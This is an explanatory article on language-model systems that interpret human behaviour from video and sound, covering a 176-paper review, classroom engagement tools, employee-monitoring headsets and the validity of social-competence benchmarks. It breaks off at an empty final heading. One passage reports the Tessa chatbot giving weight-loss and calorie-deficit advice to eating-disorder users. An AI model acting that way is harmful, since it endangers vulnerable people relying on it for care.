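# Claims of social competence in language-model systems that interpret human behaviour

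## The systems in question and the review of 176 papers about them

A growing number of computer systems use a large language model to interpret people's behaviour from video or sound. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to produce language from huge quantities of text. Some of these systems estimate whether students are paying attention. Others label the emotion in a voice, predict what a pedestrian intends to do, or drive a robot that tells stories to older people as cognitive therapy. Developers often write that their systems perceive emotion, infer intention or understand social situations. Researchers group such abilities under "social competence" or "social intelligence", meaning the ability to understand other people and act well towards them. How much of that ability the systems have depends on how these terms are defined and what the tests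 actually measure.

### From a classroom recording to a dashboard

Lecturers want to know when a class stops paying attention, and the usual way to find out is to have a trained observer sit in. In *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?*, Platt, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses video instead, which they were piloting in classrooms at Virginia Tech.

The software splits the video into frames and blurs the faces. A program called OpenPose then marks 25 points on each body and gives each point a horizontal position, a vertical position and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Another program, Gaze-LLE, estimates where in the picture each person is looking. It computes a map of likely targets, and the system keeps only the most likely point. The system saves all these numbers in a text file, then permanently deletes the frames to protect the students' privacy.

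The coordinates then go to QwQ-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had no special training for the task. It receives one minute of class at a time. The paper gives this as about twelve frames, but it also gives a rate of five frames a second, which would make 300. From the coordinates, the model generates a timeline of each student's behaviour, posture, attention and engagement. It condenses every five minutes into a summary, and the summaries into an overview of the whole lecture. The lecturer gets a web page of heat maps, student timelines and written summaries. The summaries cite particular frames so that the lecturer can verify them, but a lecturer who kept no copy of the video can check them only against the coordinates.

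A social cue is something observable in behaviour that carries social information, such as a turned head, a glance, a pause, a gesture or a tone of voice. A social inference is a conclusion drawn from cues about something nobody can observe, such as a feeling, a belief, an intention or a relationship. "This student is distracted" is a social inference. A system can get the cue right and the inference wrong. Platt and colleagues found that the model kept classing students who looked "left" as distracted when they could have been looking at a second screen. The coordinates may have been accurate, but the model had no information about where the board, the screens or the door were. Platt and colleagues list supplying that information as future work.

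Other errors arose earlier in the processing. Lecturers reported "dead zones" in the heat maps, parts of the room where the system misread students' posture and gaze or missed them altogether. So far there is only informal evidence of how accurate the engagement summaries are overall. The team compared recordings with the model's text and judged that it captured shifts in behaviour reasonably well. A formal study with about 15 human raters was still under way.

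QwQ-32B works on text only. The only information it received about the lecture was a list of positions, with no faces, voices or spoken words. This is a modality-to-text pipeline, in which other components turn video and sound into transcripts, captions, coordinates or still frames before the language model receives them. A multimodal language model takes images, video or sound as input as well as text. *ClassMind* (2025) presents a classroom-observation tool that relies on multimodal models, and acknowledges that they make things up, follow instructions less well over a full class, and have trouble placing events in time.

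An omni-model processes video, sound and text directly in one model. *Omni-MMSI* (2026) tests whether models can follow a social interaction from unprocessed sound and images, whereas earlier studies supplied correct, ready-made cues. Existing pipelines and multimodal models did poorly because they could not reliably tell which person a cue belonged to, for instance who was saying what.

Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with reference answers. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Science Instruction?* (2026) is a benchmark in which eight models, some text-only and some multimodal, classify the teaching practices in videos of school science lessons. In one condition the input is a transcript, and in another it also includes still frames from the video, so the difference in scores shows how much the frames add. Benchmarks can also separately test how well models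 perceive cues and draw inferences. Kong, Zu and colleagues, in *SIV-Bench*, define understanding an interaction as perceiving cues, inferring the mental states and relations behind them, and predicting what people will do.

### What Liu and colleagues collected

Work on these systems is scattered across robotics, medicine, education, computer vision and other fields, where researchers use "social intelligence" to mean different things. To bring this work together, six researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reviewed 176 papers in *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025. The review covers what the systems are for and which behaviours they interpret, how researchers build them, how they evaluate them, and which ethical risks they discuss.

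The review uses a comparison from earlier work on multimodal models, in which the components that process images and sound are the eyes and ears, and the language model is the brain. The comparison is convenient, but it assumes much of what the tests would have to show.

The team searched the ACM Digital Library, Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE's database for work published from January 2021 to August 2025. The queries combined a term for the model ("large language model"), one for social behaviour ("social signal", "human interaction") and one for the medium ("video understanding", "speech analysis"). The searches returned 1,350 candidates. A paper qualified if it described a system that included a language model and processed non-verbal cues from video or sound, such as gaze, facial expression, posture or tone of voice, and if it contributed something relevant to the field. The team excluded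 text-only work, as well as studies that relied mainly on wearable sensors for heart rate or skin conductance, because people cannot observe these signals in each other face to face. The team reviewed the full text of every candidate and kept 176, or 13%.

Liu and colleagues included a paper if they judged that its system showed a relevant ability, whether or not the paper mentioned social intelligence. They note that many of the papers made no explicit claim to it. The resulting corpus is broad and includes some odd cases. It covers a robot for anxious teenagers, but also work on recognising actions in first-person video and on detecting how people interact with objects. For many of the papers, then, the reviewers attributed social competence to a system whose builders may never have claimed it.

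The papers fall into seven areas:

| Area | Share | Papers (worked out from the share) | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-robot or human-agent interaction | 27.68% | 49 | Robots in homes, public spaces and services |
| Healthcare and well-being | 23.73% | 42 | A robot meant to reduce anxiety in autistic adolescents |
| Core social abilities, no particular application | 14.12% | 25 | Recognising types of action absent from the training examples |
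| Media, entertainment and content creation | 12.43% | 22 | Generating personalised comments on videos |
| Education and training | 11.86% | 21 | Analysing classroom dialogue to improve teaching |
| Security and surveillance | 5.65% | 10 | Detecting abnormal events in security footage |
| Autonomous driving | 4.52% | 8 | Predicting pedestrians' intentions |

Liu and colleagues treat the largest area, interaction with robots and agents, as basic research because those studies are more about interaction itself than any one use. Healthcare is by far the largest applied area.

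The systems mostly analyse behaviour from the outside and turn much of what they record into text before the language model processes it. Their developers generally rely on benchmarks to evaluate them. Nearly half of the papers do not mention ethics.

### How far the coding and the counts hold up

Much of the review consists of percentages, which come from coding the 176 papers. Five of the review's authors coded 15 papers by hand, developing a codebook as they went. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, to code the other 161. The prompts required the model to extract supporting quotations and give a justification before choosing a code. Human coders reviewed every result and made corrections.

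To check the procedure, the team drew a random sample of 30 papers for each coding category and compared the model's codes with those of people working independently. They report the result as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the ethical risks, with all the codes pooled, kappa was 0.717. Two coders would get that value if they agreed on 85% of cases and chance alone would give 47%. Liu and colleagues call this "substantial", the usual word for a value in that range. It is the only kappa value in the main text; the others are in an appendix.

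Using a language model to sort research papers is not circular, because sorting papers is a reading task and very different from interpreting a glance. The human coders corrected the model's work by reading the quotations and justifications it had produced. This is a good way to catch quotations that do not support their codes, but a poor way to catch passages the model skipped. Findings of absence, such as the share of papers that never mention ethics, are therefore more prone to error than findings of presence. However, the kappa of 0.717 seems to describe the model's codes before people corrected them, so the final coding could well be better than that figure suggests.

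Some of the review's counts are inconsistent. The four databases supplied 89, 307, 3 and 951 papers, which makes 1,350, but the review also gives 1,350 as the total after duplicates were removed. Perhaps the team removed the duplicates before counting the papers by database, which would help explain why Web of Science, a very large index, contributed only three. The percentages have a similar problem. The shares in the table above, and those for the six competencies that Liu and colleagues looked for in each system, correspond to whole numbers of papers only if the total is 177. Other figures, such as those for the role a system plays in an interaction, fit 176. One paper may have dropped out between two rounds of coding, or someone may have counted one twice. None of this changes a finding, since the choice of total shifts the shares for the application areas by less than a fifth of a percentage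 point, but it does make the second decimal place unreliable.

The make-up of the corpus is a more serious limit. IEEE supplied seven in ten of the candidate papers, so the search was weighted heavily towards engineering. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their keywords may have favoured audiovisual pipelines and that they may have missed work from particular venues. More than half of the papers used OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Few used Gemini, although it accepts several kinds of input, and some did not name their model at all. The search ended in August 2025, so the models covered are old by the standards of late 2026. The review is still good evidence of how researchers build and test these systems, but it provides little evidence of what a current model can do.

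### Two systems in use in 2026

Companies have put the same idea into products. Google Cloud's developer guide *Configure Gemini capabilities* explains how to switch on Affective Dialog, a feature for models that process sound directly. The model then "attempts to understand and respond based on the tone of voice" and the user's emotional expressions. The feature takes a single setting to switch on, so developers can make an application respond to emotion without building anything to detect it.

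*Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) describes a trial of a voice assistant named Patty in 500 US restaurants. Patty gives staff recipes and warns managers when the drinks machine runs low. It can also track how often employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and report this to managers. According to the Jerusalem Post, Patty listens from when a car arrives until it leaves, and the results can contribute to a "friendliness" assessment of the whole restaurant.

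A "thank you" is a cue from which friendliness is inferred. A count of polite words cannot distinguish a warm thank-you from a weary one. That may be part of the reason Burger King hopes to capture the tone of conversations as well, a goal that Privacy Guides' *Burger King is Rolling Out AI in Employees’ Headsets* (2026) attributes to the company's chief digital officer. Burger King told Durbin that the purpose is coaching and that "it's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts".

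Elsewhere in the industry, some tools do rank individual workers, and the rankings can affect scheduling, discipline and job security, according to QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026). The article summarises an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main into tools that Domino's, Papa Johns, Burger King and other chains use or are testing, but it does not match the ranking tools to particular chains. Workers object that the technology can overlook what was happening in the restaurant at the time.

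## What social competence is and how papers credit it to systems

Psychologists have tried to define social competence for about a century, mostly under the name of social intelligence. AI researchers borrowed their definitions and changed them.

### Understanding people and acting well towards them

Discussions of social competence usually start with *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920), an article in Harper's magazine by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. Thorndike argued that nobody is equally intelligent at everything. He distinguished mechanical intelligence (for dealing with things), abstract intelligence (for ideas and symbols) and social intelligence (for people). He defined social intelligence as being able to "understand and manage" other people, both adults and children, and to deal with them wisely. He wrote that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for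 lack of it.

His definition has two sides, understanding people and acting well towards them. Later psychologists mostly kept only one. In *Social Intelligence*, a review of how psychologists had defined and measured the ability, Weis and Süß (2005) found only one other definition with both, Philip Vernon's from 1933. It combined insight into strangers' moods and personalities with getting along with others and being at ease in society. Moss and Hunt wrote only of getting along with others in their 1927 definition, and James Wedeck's, from 1947, covered only judging people's feelings, moods and motivation correctly.

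The studies in that review suggest that the two sides are only loosely connected. In a 1995 study, researchers filmed first meetings between a man and a woman and rated how well participants handled them. The participants also took tests of social perception, in which they grouped similar facial expressions or named the mental state behind a remark. Social perception correlated at 0.67 with academic intelligence, but at only 0.54 with handling the meeting well. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) In a 1984 study, participants played a doctor interviewing a patient. Few measures of academic intelligence were closely related to how well they did, and some were negatively related to it.

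The results of studies of social intelligence depended heavily on whether researchers used written tests, questionnaires or observed behaviour. *Reviving the search for social intelligence* also reports only limited success in isolating a single social intelligence distinct from academic intelligence. So AI researchers took over a concept that covers loosely related abilities and has no agreed overall measure.

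Thorndike doubted that a standard test could capture social intelligence. He imagined showing a child photographs of women's faces and asking which woman was worried, or which one the child would ask for help. But he thought pictures might be a poor substitute for reality, and that for most purposes "a genuine situation with real persons is essential". To show social intelligence, people need someone to respond to, time to adapt, and the use of face, voice and gesture. A benchmark made of video clips includes faces and voices, but the people in the clips can't respond to the person or system being tested.

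Some tests of language models separate social awareness from social facility, the ability to act smoothly in relationships. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. They wrote 500 multiple-choice questions from Reddit posts asking for help with a social problem, and took the correct answers from the replies that other users endorsed most.

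For *SocialEval*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories. The model plays the main character, picks each next line from a short list, and scores if the character achieves a goal, such as escaping a bully. Separate questions test whether the model can pick the line that shows a particular skill. In Chinese, the best model scored 3.2% below the average person on the skill questions but 23.8% below at reaching goals. In English, the gaps were 4.6% and 17.2%. The models tended to choose kind and positive lines even when these led to failure.

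The human comparison came from only 20 graduate students, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so those gaps may well have closed. The design is still useful because it can show when a model recognises a skill but uses it badly. However, both tests measure action by multiple choice, and picking a good line from a list is easier than thinking of one during an argument.

### How the list of competencies changed

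Weis and Süß proposed a model of social intelligence with five cognitive parts: understanding, memory, perception, creativity and knowledge. They placed social behaviour outside the five, as an outcome that also depends on mood, personality, aims and the situation. Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, applied the five to machines, with reasoning in place of understanding, and added interaction as a sixth. By agents they mean programs or robots that sense what others feel, do and think, reason about it, learn from it and respond. Liu and colleagues adapted these six competencies and coded each system in their review for the presence of each one:

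| Competency | What the system does | Share | Papers (worked out from a total of 177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Picks out socially relevant signals, such as an emotion or the direction of a gaze | 100% | 177 |
| Knowledge | Applies information about context, roles and norms | 97.74% | 173 |
| Reasoning | Infers hidden states, intentions or causes from cues | 95.48% | 169 |
| Memory | Keeps social information and retrieves it later, such as a face or a past conversation | 69.49% | 123 |
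| Interaction | Takes part in a real-time exchange in which each side adapts to the other | 41.81% | 74 |
| Creativity | Produces responses that are new in their context and socially effective | 18.08% | 32 |

Most of the names come from psychology, but some of their meanings have changed. Weis and Süß used "social perception" to mean picking up social information quickly, and deliberately excluded interpretation. Mathur and colleagues give reading tension from body language as an example of perception, and Liu and colleagues give emotion recognition. Both examples are social inferences, so the category now includes inferences as well as cues and overlaps with reasoning.

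The meaning of creativity has changed even more. In the psychological tests, creativity is the ability to think of many interpretations of a social situation, or many ways to deal with it. Mathur and colleagues define it as reasoning about how a situation could have been otherwise, and note that it is sometimes called theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and use them to explain or predict behaviour. Liu and colleagues coded for new and effective responses, but their discussion returns to the older idea of finding several interpretations.

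The 18.08% figure could change considerably with the definition of creativity. If theory of mind counted as creativity, many of the 169 papers coded for reasoning might qualify. A robot that produces a single new gesture would no longer count if creativity meant offering a teacher several explanations for a student's silence, such as thinking or hesitating.

### What the percentages count

The 100% figure for social perception follows from how the team chose its papers. The review included only systems that process non-verbal cues, and such systems almost certainly pick out socially relevant signals.

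The category is also broad. Liu and colleagues count action recognition as a basic social perception task, so a program that labels film of someone cooking alone can count as having social perception, regardless of what its developers claimed.

The coding also does not depend on success. A system is coded as having a competency if it attempts the task, however badly it does. Ten of the papers report no evaluation, and all ten count towards the 100%.

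A likely defence of the review is that it maps what researchers try to build. It often says that papers "target" or "focus on" a competency, and a map of those aims is useful because it shows where few people are working. But the review also says that systems are "skilled at analyzing and interpreting human social behavior" and that they "excel at perception and recognition". A count of attempts to build such systems cannot support either statement.

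Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers build many systems to interpret people and far fewer to act among them, but part of this difference probably comes from how they selected papers. Their search terms for video and sound were all about understanding or analysis, so papers about understanding people were more likely to enter the corpus than papers about acting towards them. They also acknowledge that their focus on how models interpret input may underplay work on what models generate. However, the 42% for interaction may be too high given how the category is defined, since only 35 papers, or 20%, present a system that takes an active part in an exchange.

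### A spoon, a silence and a group

A single category can cover very different cases. IntentQA, as Liu and colleagues describe it, uses a language model to supply common sense about what people in a video intend, such as that someone who puts a spoon in their mouth is probably eating. This example involves an action, background knowledge and an inferred intention, so it seems to qualify as perception, knowledge and reasoning. Yet it involves only one person and requires almost no insight into that person's mind, because most people who put a spoon in their mouth are eating. It would be harder if the person were a parent pretending to eat so that a toddler would copy. The intention would then concern somebody else, and the usual assumption would give the wrong answer.

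Liu and colleagues find that most systems rely on generic common sense of this kind and take little account of the norms of a particular place. They single out ClassMeta as the exception, a virtual classmate for lessons in virtual reality that can break a silence at the right moment and correct off-topic chatter appropriately. The 97.74% for social knowledge therefore mostly counts something weaker than the psychological concept.

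ClassMeta is a much better candidate for social competence, since it acts among people and its behaviour suits a classroom in particular. But a well-timed remark could come from a fixed rule to speak after ten seconds of silence, or from a judgement that the students are stuck and no longer thinking. To find out which, a tester would need silences of equal length that call for different responses. The difference also matters for the psychological concept, because Weis and Süß reserve social knowledge for know-how that people cannot state or teach explicitly, so the ten-second rule, which anyone could state, would not count.

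Another problem is that many systems analyse people individually even when they are in a group, which Liu and colleagues call "parallel individual analysis in group contexts". They found that 63.6% of the papers analyse individuals, 32.9% analyse pairs and 26.7% analyse larger groups, though a paper could count in more than one category. Platt and colleagues' classroom system partly analyses students individually, with a separate timeline for each.

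Scoring each person separately does no harm when measuring posture, but some of what people want to know about a group can only be found in how its members interact. Mathur and colleagues cite a theory in which rapport consists of mutual attentiveness, positivity and coordination. One person's face may show positivity, but mutual attentiveness and coordination require at least two people. Five separate engagement scores don't show who was responding to whom. Only about five papers in the review, or 2.8%, analyse social networks. One of them maps communication within medical teams.

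The systems also concentrate on very short periods. Immediate behaviour is analysed in 94.3% of the papers and short-term behaviour in 82.9%, but only 15 papers (8.5%) deal with the long term. Therefore, of the 123 papers coded for social memory (69.49%), at least 108 do not follow anyone's behaviour over a long period. In many of these, memory may mean little more than access to the earlier part of a conversation.

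A person's past behaviour matters because the same cue can mean different things in different people. Mathur and colleagues point out that a pause a tenth of a second longer than usual for a speaker can signal reluctance. To use that cue, a system must have observed the speaker long enough to establish their usual pause length.

### Measuring the wording

Researchers have also measured how often papers describe machines in human terms. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed a measure of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things. Their method takes a sentence about a system, hides the words that name the system, and has a language model called RoBERTa estimate which words would fit the gap. If "he" or "she" fits better than "it", the sentence presents the system as a person. The score is

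A = ln (P_human / P_non-human)

where P_human is the total probability of the human pronouns and P_non-human that of the non-human ones. At a score of 0 the two are equally likely, and at 1 a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. Most sentences score well below 0. In a random sample the average was −3.28, a value at which non-human pronouns are about 27 times as likely.

To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Above-average scores were significantly more common among the sentences they judged anthropomorphic. The team then scored the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023 and found that the average had risen. Papers about language models scored higher than others. Among the larger research categories, some of the highest scores came from work on multimedia, speech, sound and images, the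 fields that provide visual and audio processing for the systems in Liu and colleagues' review, and news headlines scored even higher.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used the score to calculate the share of abstracts with at least one sentence above 0. Among 158,847 computer science papers, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an archive of computational linguistics papers, it rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022.

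The trends are more trustworthy than the levels. The reported shares of anthropomorphic abstracts are 11% in computational linguistics in 2022 and 34% in computer science a month later, which is odd because Cheng and colleagues found computational linguistics to be the most anthropomorphic of the ten largest fields they compared. The two collections probably differ in content or processing. One anthropomorphic sentence is also enough for an abstract to count, so abstracts that mention their systems more often have more chances to be counted.

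A larger problem is that wording is a limited guide to the strength of a claim. One of the high-scoring examples that Cheng and colleagues print begins "Large language models don't actually think", which is a denial that models are like people. "Outperform" is typical of low-scoring sentences, so a paper could claim that its model outperforms psychologists at judging emotion and still score low. The team advises researchers to choose verbs carefully and to write that a model performs poorly, not that it "struggles". This removes a suggestion of feeling but does not show the reader how much the evidence supports.

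### Four claims of rising strength

To judge a claim, it helps to consider what would have to be true for it to hold. The following sentences, made up for illustration but of a kind common in papers, could all describe the same classroom system and the same test result:

| Claim | Example sentence | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Matches labels | "The model agrees with observers' engagement labels on 80% of clips." | The model's answers and the labels agree on this set of clips |
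| Tracks the state | "The model detects when students are engaged." | The answers change as the students' actual engagement changes |
| Does so in new settings | "The model detects engagement in classrooms." | The same holds for other students, teachers, rooms and cameras |
| Understands the person | "The model understands why a student has lost interest." | The model can relate the state to the student's beliefs, aims and circumstances, and use this to explain or predict what the student does |

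The first sentence describes the observers' opinions, whereas the second describes the students' minds. Mathur and colleagues warn that the people in an interaction and those who label it afterwards may interpret it differently, and that researchers are still working out how to define attributes such as rapport. If the observers misjudged a student, a model that judged the student correctly would receive a lower score. Psychologists call an unobservable attribute a construct, and whether a score can stand for it is a question of construct validity.

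The third sentence is worded almost like the second, but it covers every classroom. Platt and colleagues' system mistook a look to the left for distraction. That error might do no damage in a room where everything worth looking at is straight ahead, and a test held only there would not reveal it.

The fourth sentence raises the disputed question of whether a machine can understand anyone. Some researchers avoid this question by defining their terms. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests given to language models, uses "construct" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses and makes no claim about a psychological state behind it.

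A claim that a model lacks understanding needs evidence as strong as a claim that it has it. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models cannot "understand" what social intelligence is, because models told to show a high level of it did worse on their multiple-choice questions. This result shows that the instruction lowered the models' scores, but much more evidence would be needed to show that they lacked understanding.

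All four sentences concern only the first half of Thorndike's definition. A claim that a system acts well needs separate evidence, because a system could correctly infer that a student has lost interest and still respond badly, for example by announcing it to the whole class.

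## The argument from a test score to a claim of competence

The same test result may be reported as "the model agrees with observers' labels on 80% of clips" or as "the model recognises disengagement", but inferring the second claim from the first requires several assumptions. Psychologists have worked on how to state and check such assumptions since the 1950s, because they also test people for attributes that nobody can observe.

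### Construct validity

An employer may give applicants a test of handling blocks to predict how well they will work, and can check the test simply by seeing whether the high scorers turn out to be better workers. A test of anxiety or hostility can't be checked this way, because no single observation settles how anxious or hostile someone is. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate a test of such an attribute, or construct.

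Cronbach and Meehl's main example is a made-up test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But once someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, rival explanations matter, such as that it measures academic ambition. In the example, scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. All of these results fit anxiety, and the weak correlations count against ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations between a construct, other constructs and observable behaviour a nomological network. A test gains support when predictions from the network come true. They add that a plausible story about why the test ought to work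 is not enough to validate it.

One real example is a kind of empathy test in which a judge observed someone briefly and then predicted that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceived people in general. For instance, a judge who expects everyone to give the most common answers can do well without noticing anything about the particular person. The scores were therefore not evidence of skill at reading cues. Benchmarks today have the same problem when a model can answer the questions without seeing the clip they are about.

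Cronbach and Meehl also warned against treating the standard used to check a test as beyond doubt. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent, and physicists developed a theory that explained its readings, so nobody now corrects those readings by touch. A model could likewise come to judge attention better than the annotators who labelled its test clips, but showing this would take other evidence, such as better predictions of what students remember.

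Psychologists long treated validity as three separate types, any of which could substitute for the others. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, rejected this view as fragmented and incomplete, partly because it ignored the social consequences of using scores. Messick also named two general threats to any interpretation of test scores. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may partly depend on something irrelevant, such as reading speed in a mathematics test.

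Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure, most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). For Kane, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of scores and not to the test itself. A written driving test can be good evidence that someone knows the road signs and poor evidence that they drive safely. Kane's procedure is to write down every inference between the test-taker's answers and the final claim, and then to check each one. If any inference fails, so does the claim. Three of them matter most here:

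- **Scoring** goes from the responses to a score.
- **Generalisation** goes from the items in the test to all the items it could have contained.
- **Extrapolation** goes from performance on such items to life outside the test.

Some psychologists find this approach too permissive because it can accommodate any interpretation and any kind of evidence. They would call a test valid only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. For software that interprets people, both views require much the same work, since someone has to check that the system's answers follow the attribute.

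### From 80% of clips to "recognises disengagement"

Suppose a team gives a model 500 ten-second clips, each showing one student in a lecture. Annotators have labelled every clip "engaged" or "disengaged". The model's label matches the annotators' on 400 clips, or 80%, and the team writes that the model "recognises disengagement".

**Scoring.** The 80% hides which clips the model got right:

| | Model answers "engaged" | Model answers "disengaged" | Total |
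|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators chose "engaged" | 350 | 25 | 375 |
| Annotators chose "disengaged" | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

Three quarters of the clips are labelled "engaged", so a program that always gave that answer would score 75%. The model found only 50 of the 125 disengaged clips, or 40%, so "recognises disengagement" is already a generous description. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675), or about 0.38. The score could also be wrong because the annotators were careless or because a script misread some of the model's answers. To repair this step, the team could report results separately for each label, compare the model with the program that always answers "engaged", publish how often the annotators agreed with each other, and check a sample of the scoring by hand.

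**Generalisation.** If the 500 clips were independent, the margin of error at the usual 95% level would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. But suppose they show only 60 students, with eight or nine clips each. A model that misreads a student once will probably do so again, so the clips carry less information than 500 separate students would. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by

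1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of clips per student, and ρ is how alike the model's results are within one student's clips, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With m = 8.33 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.2 and the margin grows to about 6.3 points. The team can then no longer be confident that the model beats the program that always answers "engaged".

If the team discarded every clip the annotators disagreed on, the 80% score applies only to clear cases. The team could fix these weaknesses by drawing clips at random from a defined set of lectures, keeping the ambiguous ones, and adding students rather than more clips of the same students.

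**Extrapolation.** *Generalisation* covers only the tasks that a test could reasonably have included. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) distinguishes these tasks from a wider domain, and the claim about disengagement belongs to that domain because it is about students' minds and classrooms in general. A student who looks down may be taking notes, and one who looks at the lecturer may be thinking about something else. Other classrooms may also have a different share of disengaged students. In a class where only 5% of clips show a disengaged student, a model with the same rates of hits and false alarms would flag about 83 clips in every 1,000. Only 20 of those flags would be correct, even though the model's overall accuracy would rise to 91%.

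Repairing this step requires new studies. The team could ask students at random moments what they were thinking about, or quiz them on what the lecturer had just explained, and check whether the model's answers predict the results. The team could also ask some students to keep their eyes on the lecturer while counting backwards in sevens. If the model classed them as engaged, it would be tracking posture and gaze more than attention. The model would need separate tests for other rooms, age groups and cameras.

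The primer *Validation of educational assessments* sorts evidence from human assessments similarly. Careful selection and training of raters supports scoring, a good sampling strategy supports generalisation, and a realistic context supports extrapolation. A larger sample of clips is therefore not evidence that the labels match what students were thinking.

### A narrow test with a broad name

Even a team that checked all three steps would need to say what it means by disengagement. Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, argue that tests of social abilities often go wrong at this earlier point. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

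1. A social ability has several parts, and it is possible to have one without the others.
2. A benchmark usually exercises only some of the parts.
3. Only a theory of the ability can tell readers which parts those are, and what a good score implies about the rest.
4. Many benchmark developers state no theory, or cite one without connecting it to the task.
5. Readers therefore take a high score as evidence of the whole ability. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues call this a "validity illusion".

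Empathy illustrates the gap between a test score and a claim of competence. Psychologists distinguish between recognising that someone is distressed, being moved to help, and becoming distressed oneself. Yet several benchmarks mainly test whether a model can identify an emotion or respond in a matching tone. Two models that correctly label a message as anxious would get the same score, even if one then offered calm support and the other echoed the anxiety and made it worse. A person who recognises emotions in order to exploit them would also do well on such a test.

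The premises vary in strength. The evidence that empathy has separable parts comes from people, and the parts may not separate in the same way in a language model, which is a good reason to test each one directly. On the fourth premise, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78.2% define what they set out to measure. That is better than the argument might suggest, although 47.8% of those definitions are contested. A definition also need not include an account of how the parts of an ability relate, as a theory would.

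The fifth premise has the least support. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues cite papers that draw broad conclusions from narrow tests, but they did not measure how readers interpret scores. Their opening example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew in 2023 after it gave users advice about weight loss and calorie deficits. Tessa shows the harm a system can do when it lacks an ability its role requires. But they cite no benchmark score for Tessa, so the case is not evidence that a score misled anyone. They are still right that surpassing humans on a benchmark named after an ability differs from surpassing them at the ability, a point the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also makes in a quote in Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*.

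### Whether a card would change the claims

As a remedy, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues propose the Theory Trace Card, a short form to accompany a benchmark or a study that uses one. It has four fields, which the classroom team might complete like this:

| Field | What it records | Entry for the classroom test |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The theory of the ability and the parts it distinguishes | Engagement has behavioural, emotional and cognitive parts |
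| Components exercised | The parts that the task is meant to test | Behavioural engagement |
| Task operationalisation | What the model must do, under which restrictions, and how it is scored | Choose one of two labels for a ten-second clip; score by agreement with annotators |
| Inference and limitations | How performance counts as evidence, and where that evidence stops | Supports claims about visible behaviour in these lectures, but not about students' thoughts or other classrooms |

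The claim "recognises disengagement" would look too broad next to this card. The card would also let a reader who rejects the theory see exactly what to dispute. Adding it requires no change to the test.

A completed card can still contain an unsupported inference. In Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues' card for a hypothetical empathy test, the model picks an emotion label for a short description of someone's situation, and they treat success as support for perspective-taking. But a model might choose "sad" just because the description mentions a funeral. In their card for EmpatheticDialogues, an existing benchmark, they list compassion among the components exercised and then conclude that performance supports "cognitive empathy", which is not one of the listed components. They also had to pick the closest of the theories they considered, because the benchmark's developers had not used any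 of them. They acknowledge that different people may fill in the same card differently, and that a card cannot ensure that its assumptions are right or stop readers from seeing models as human.

They did not test whether cards change what researchers claim, and recent papers suggest that awareness of the problem does not fully prevent it. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) cites Kane and limits its scores to "observed performance rather than underlying competence", but keeps "Understanding" in its title. *SocialArena* (2026) warns that role-play benchmarks may overestimate models' social intelligence, because models that keep up a consistent style do much worse when an evaluation probes their reasoning. It then concludes that the "true bottleneck" of social intelligence is acting, not understanding, because human critiques concentrated on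 reasoning about behaviour. But people may criticise behaviour most because it is easiest to notice.

Documentation helps outsiders find faults in benchmarks. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reviews the documentation of 26 benchmarks and lists 57 ways a benchmark can fail, with 196 ways to reduce the risk. A Theory Trace Card would probably help careful readers more than it would change the wording of abstracts. It might change the wording too if peer reviewers compared the abstract with the card and asked for revisions whenever the abstract claimed more than the card did.

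### How benchmarks fare

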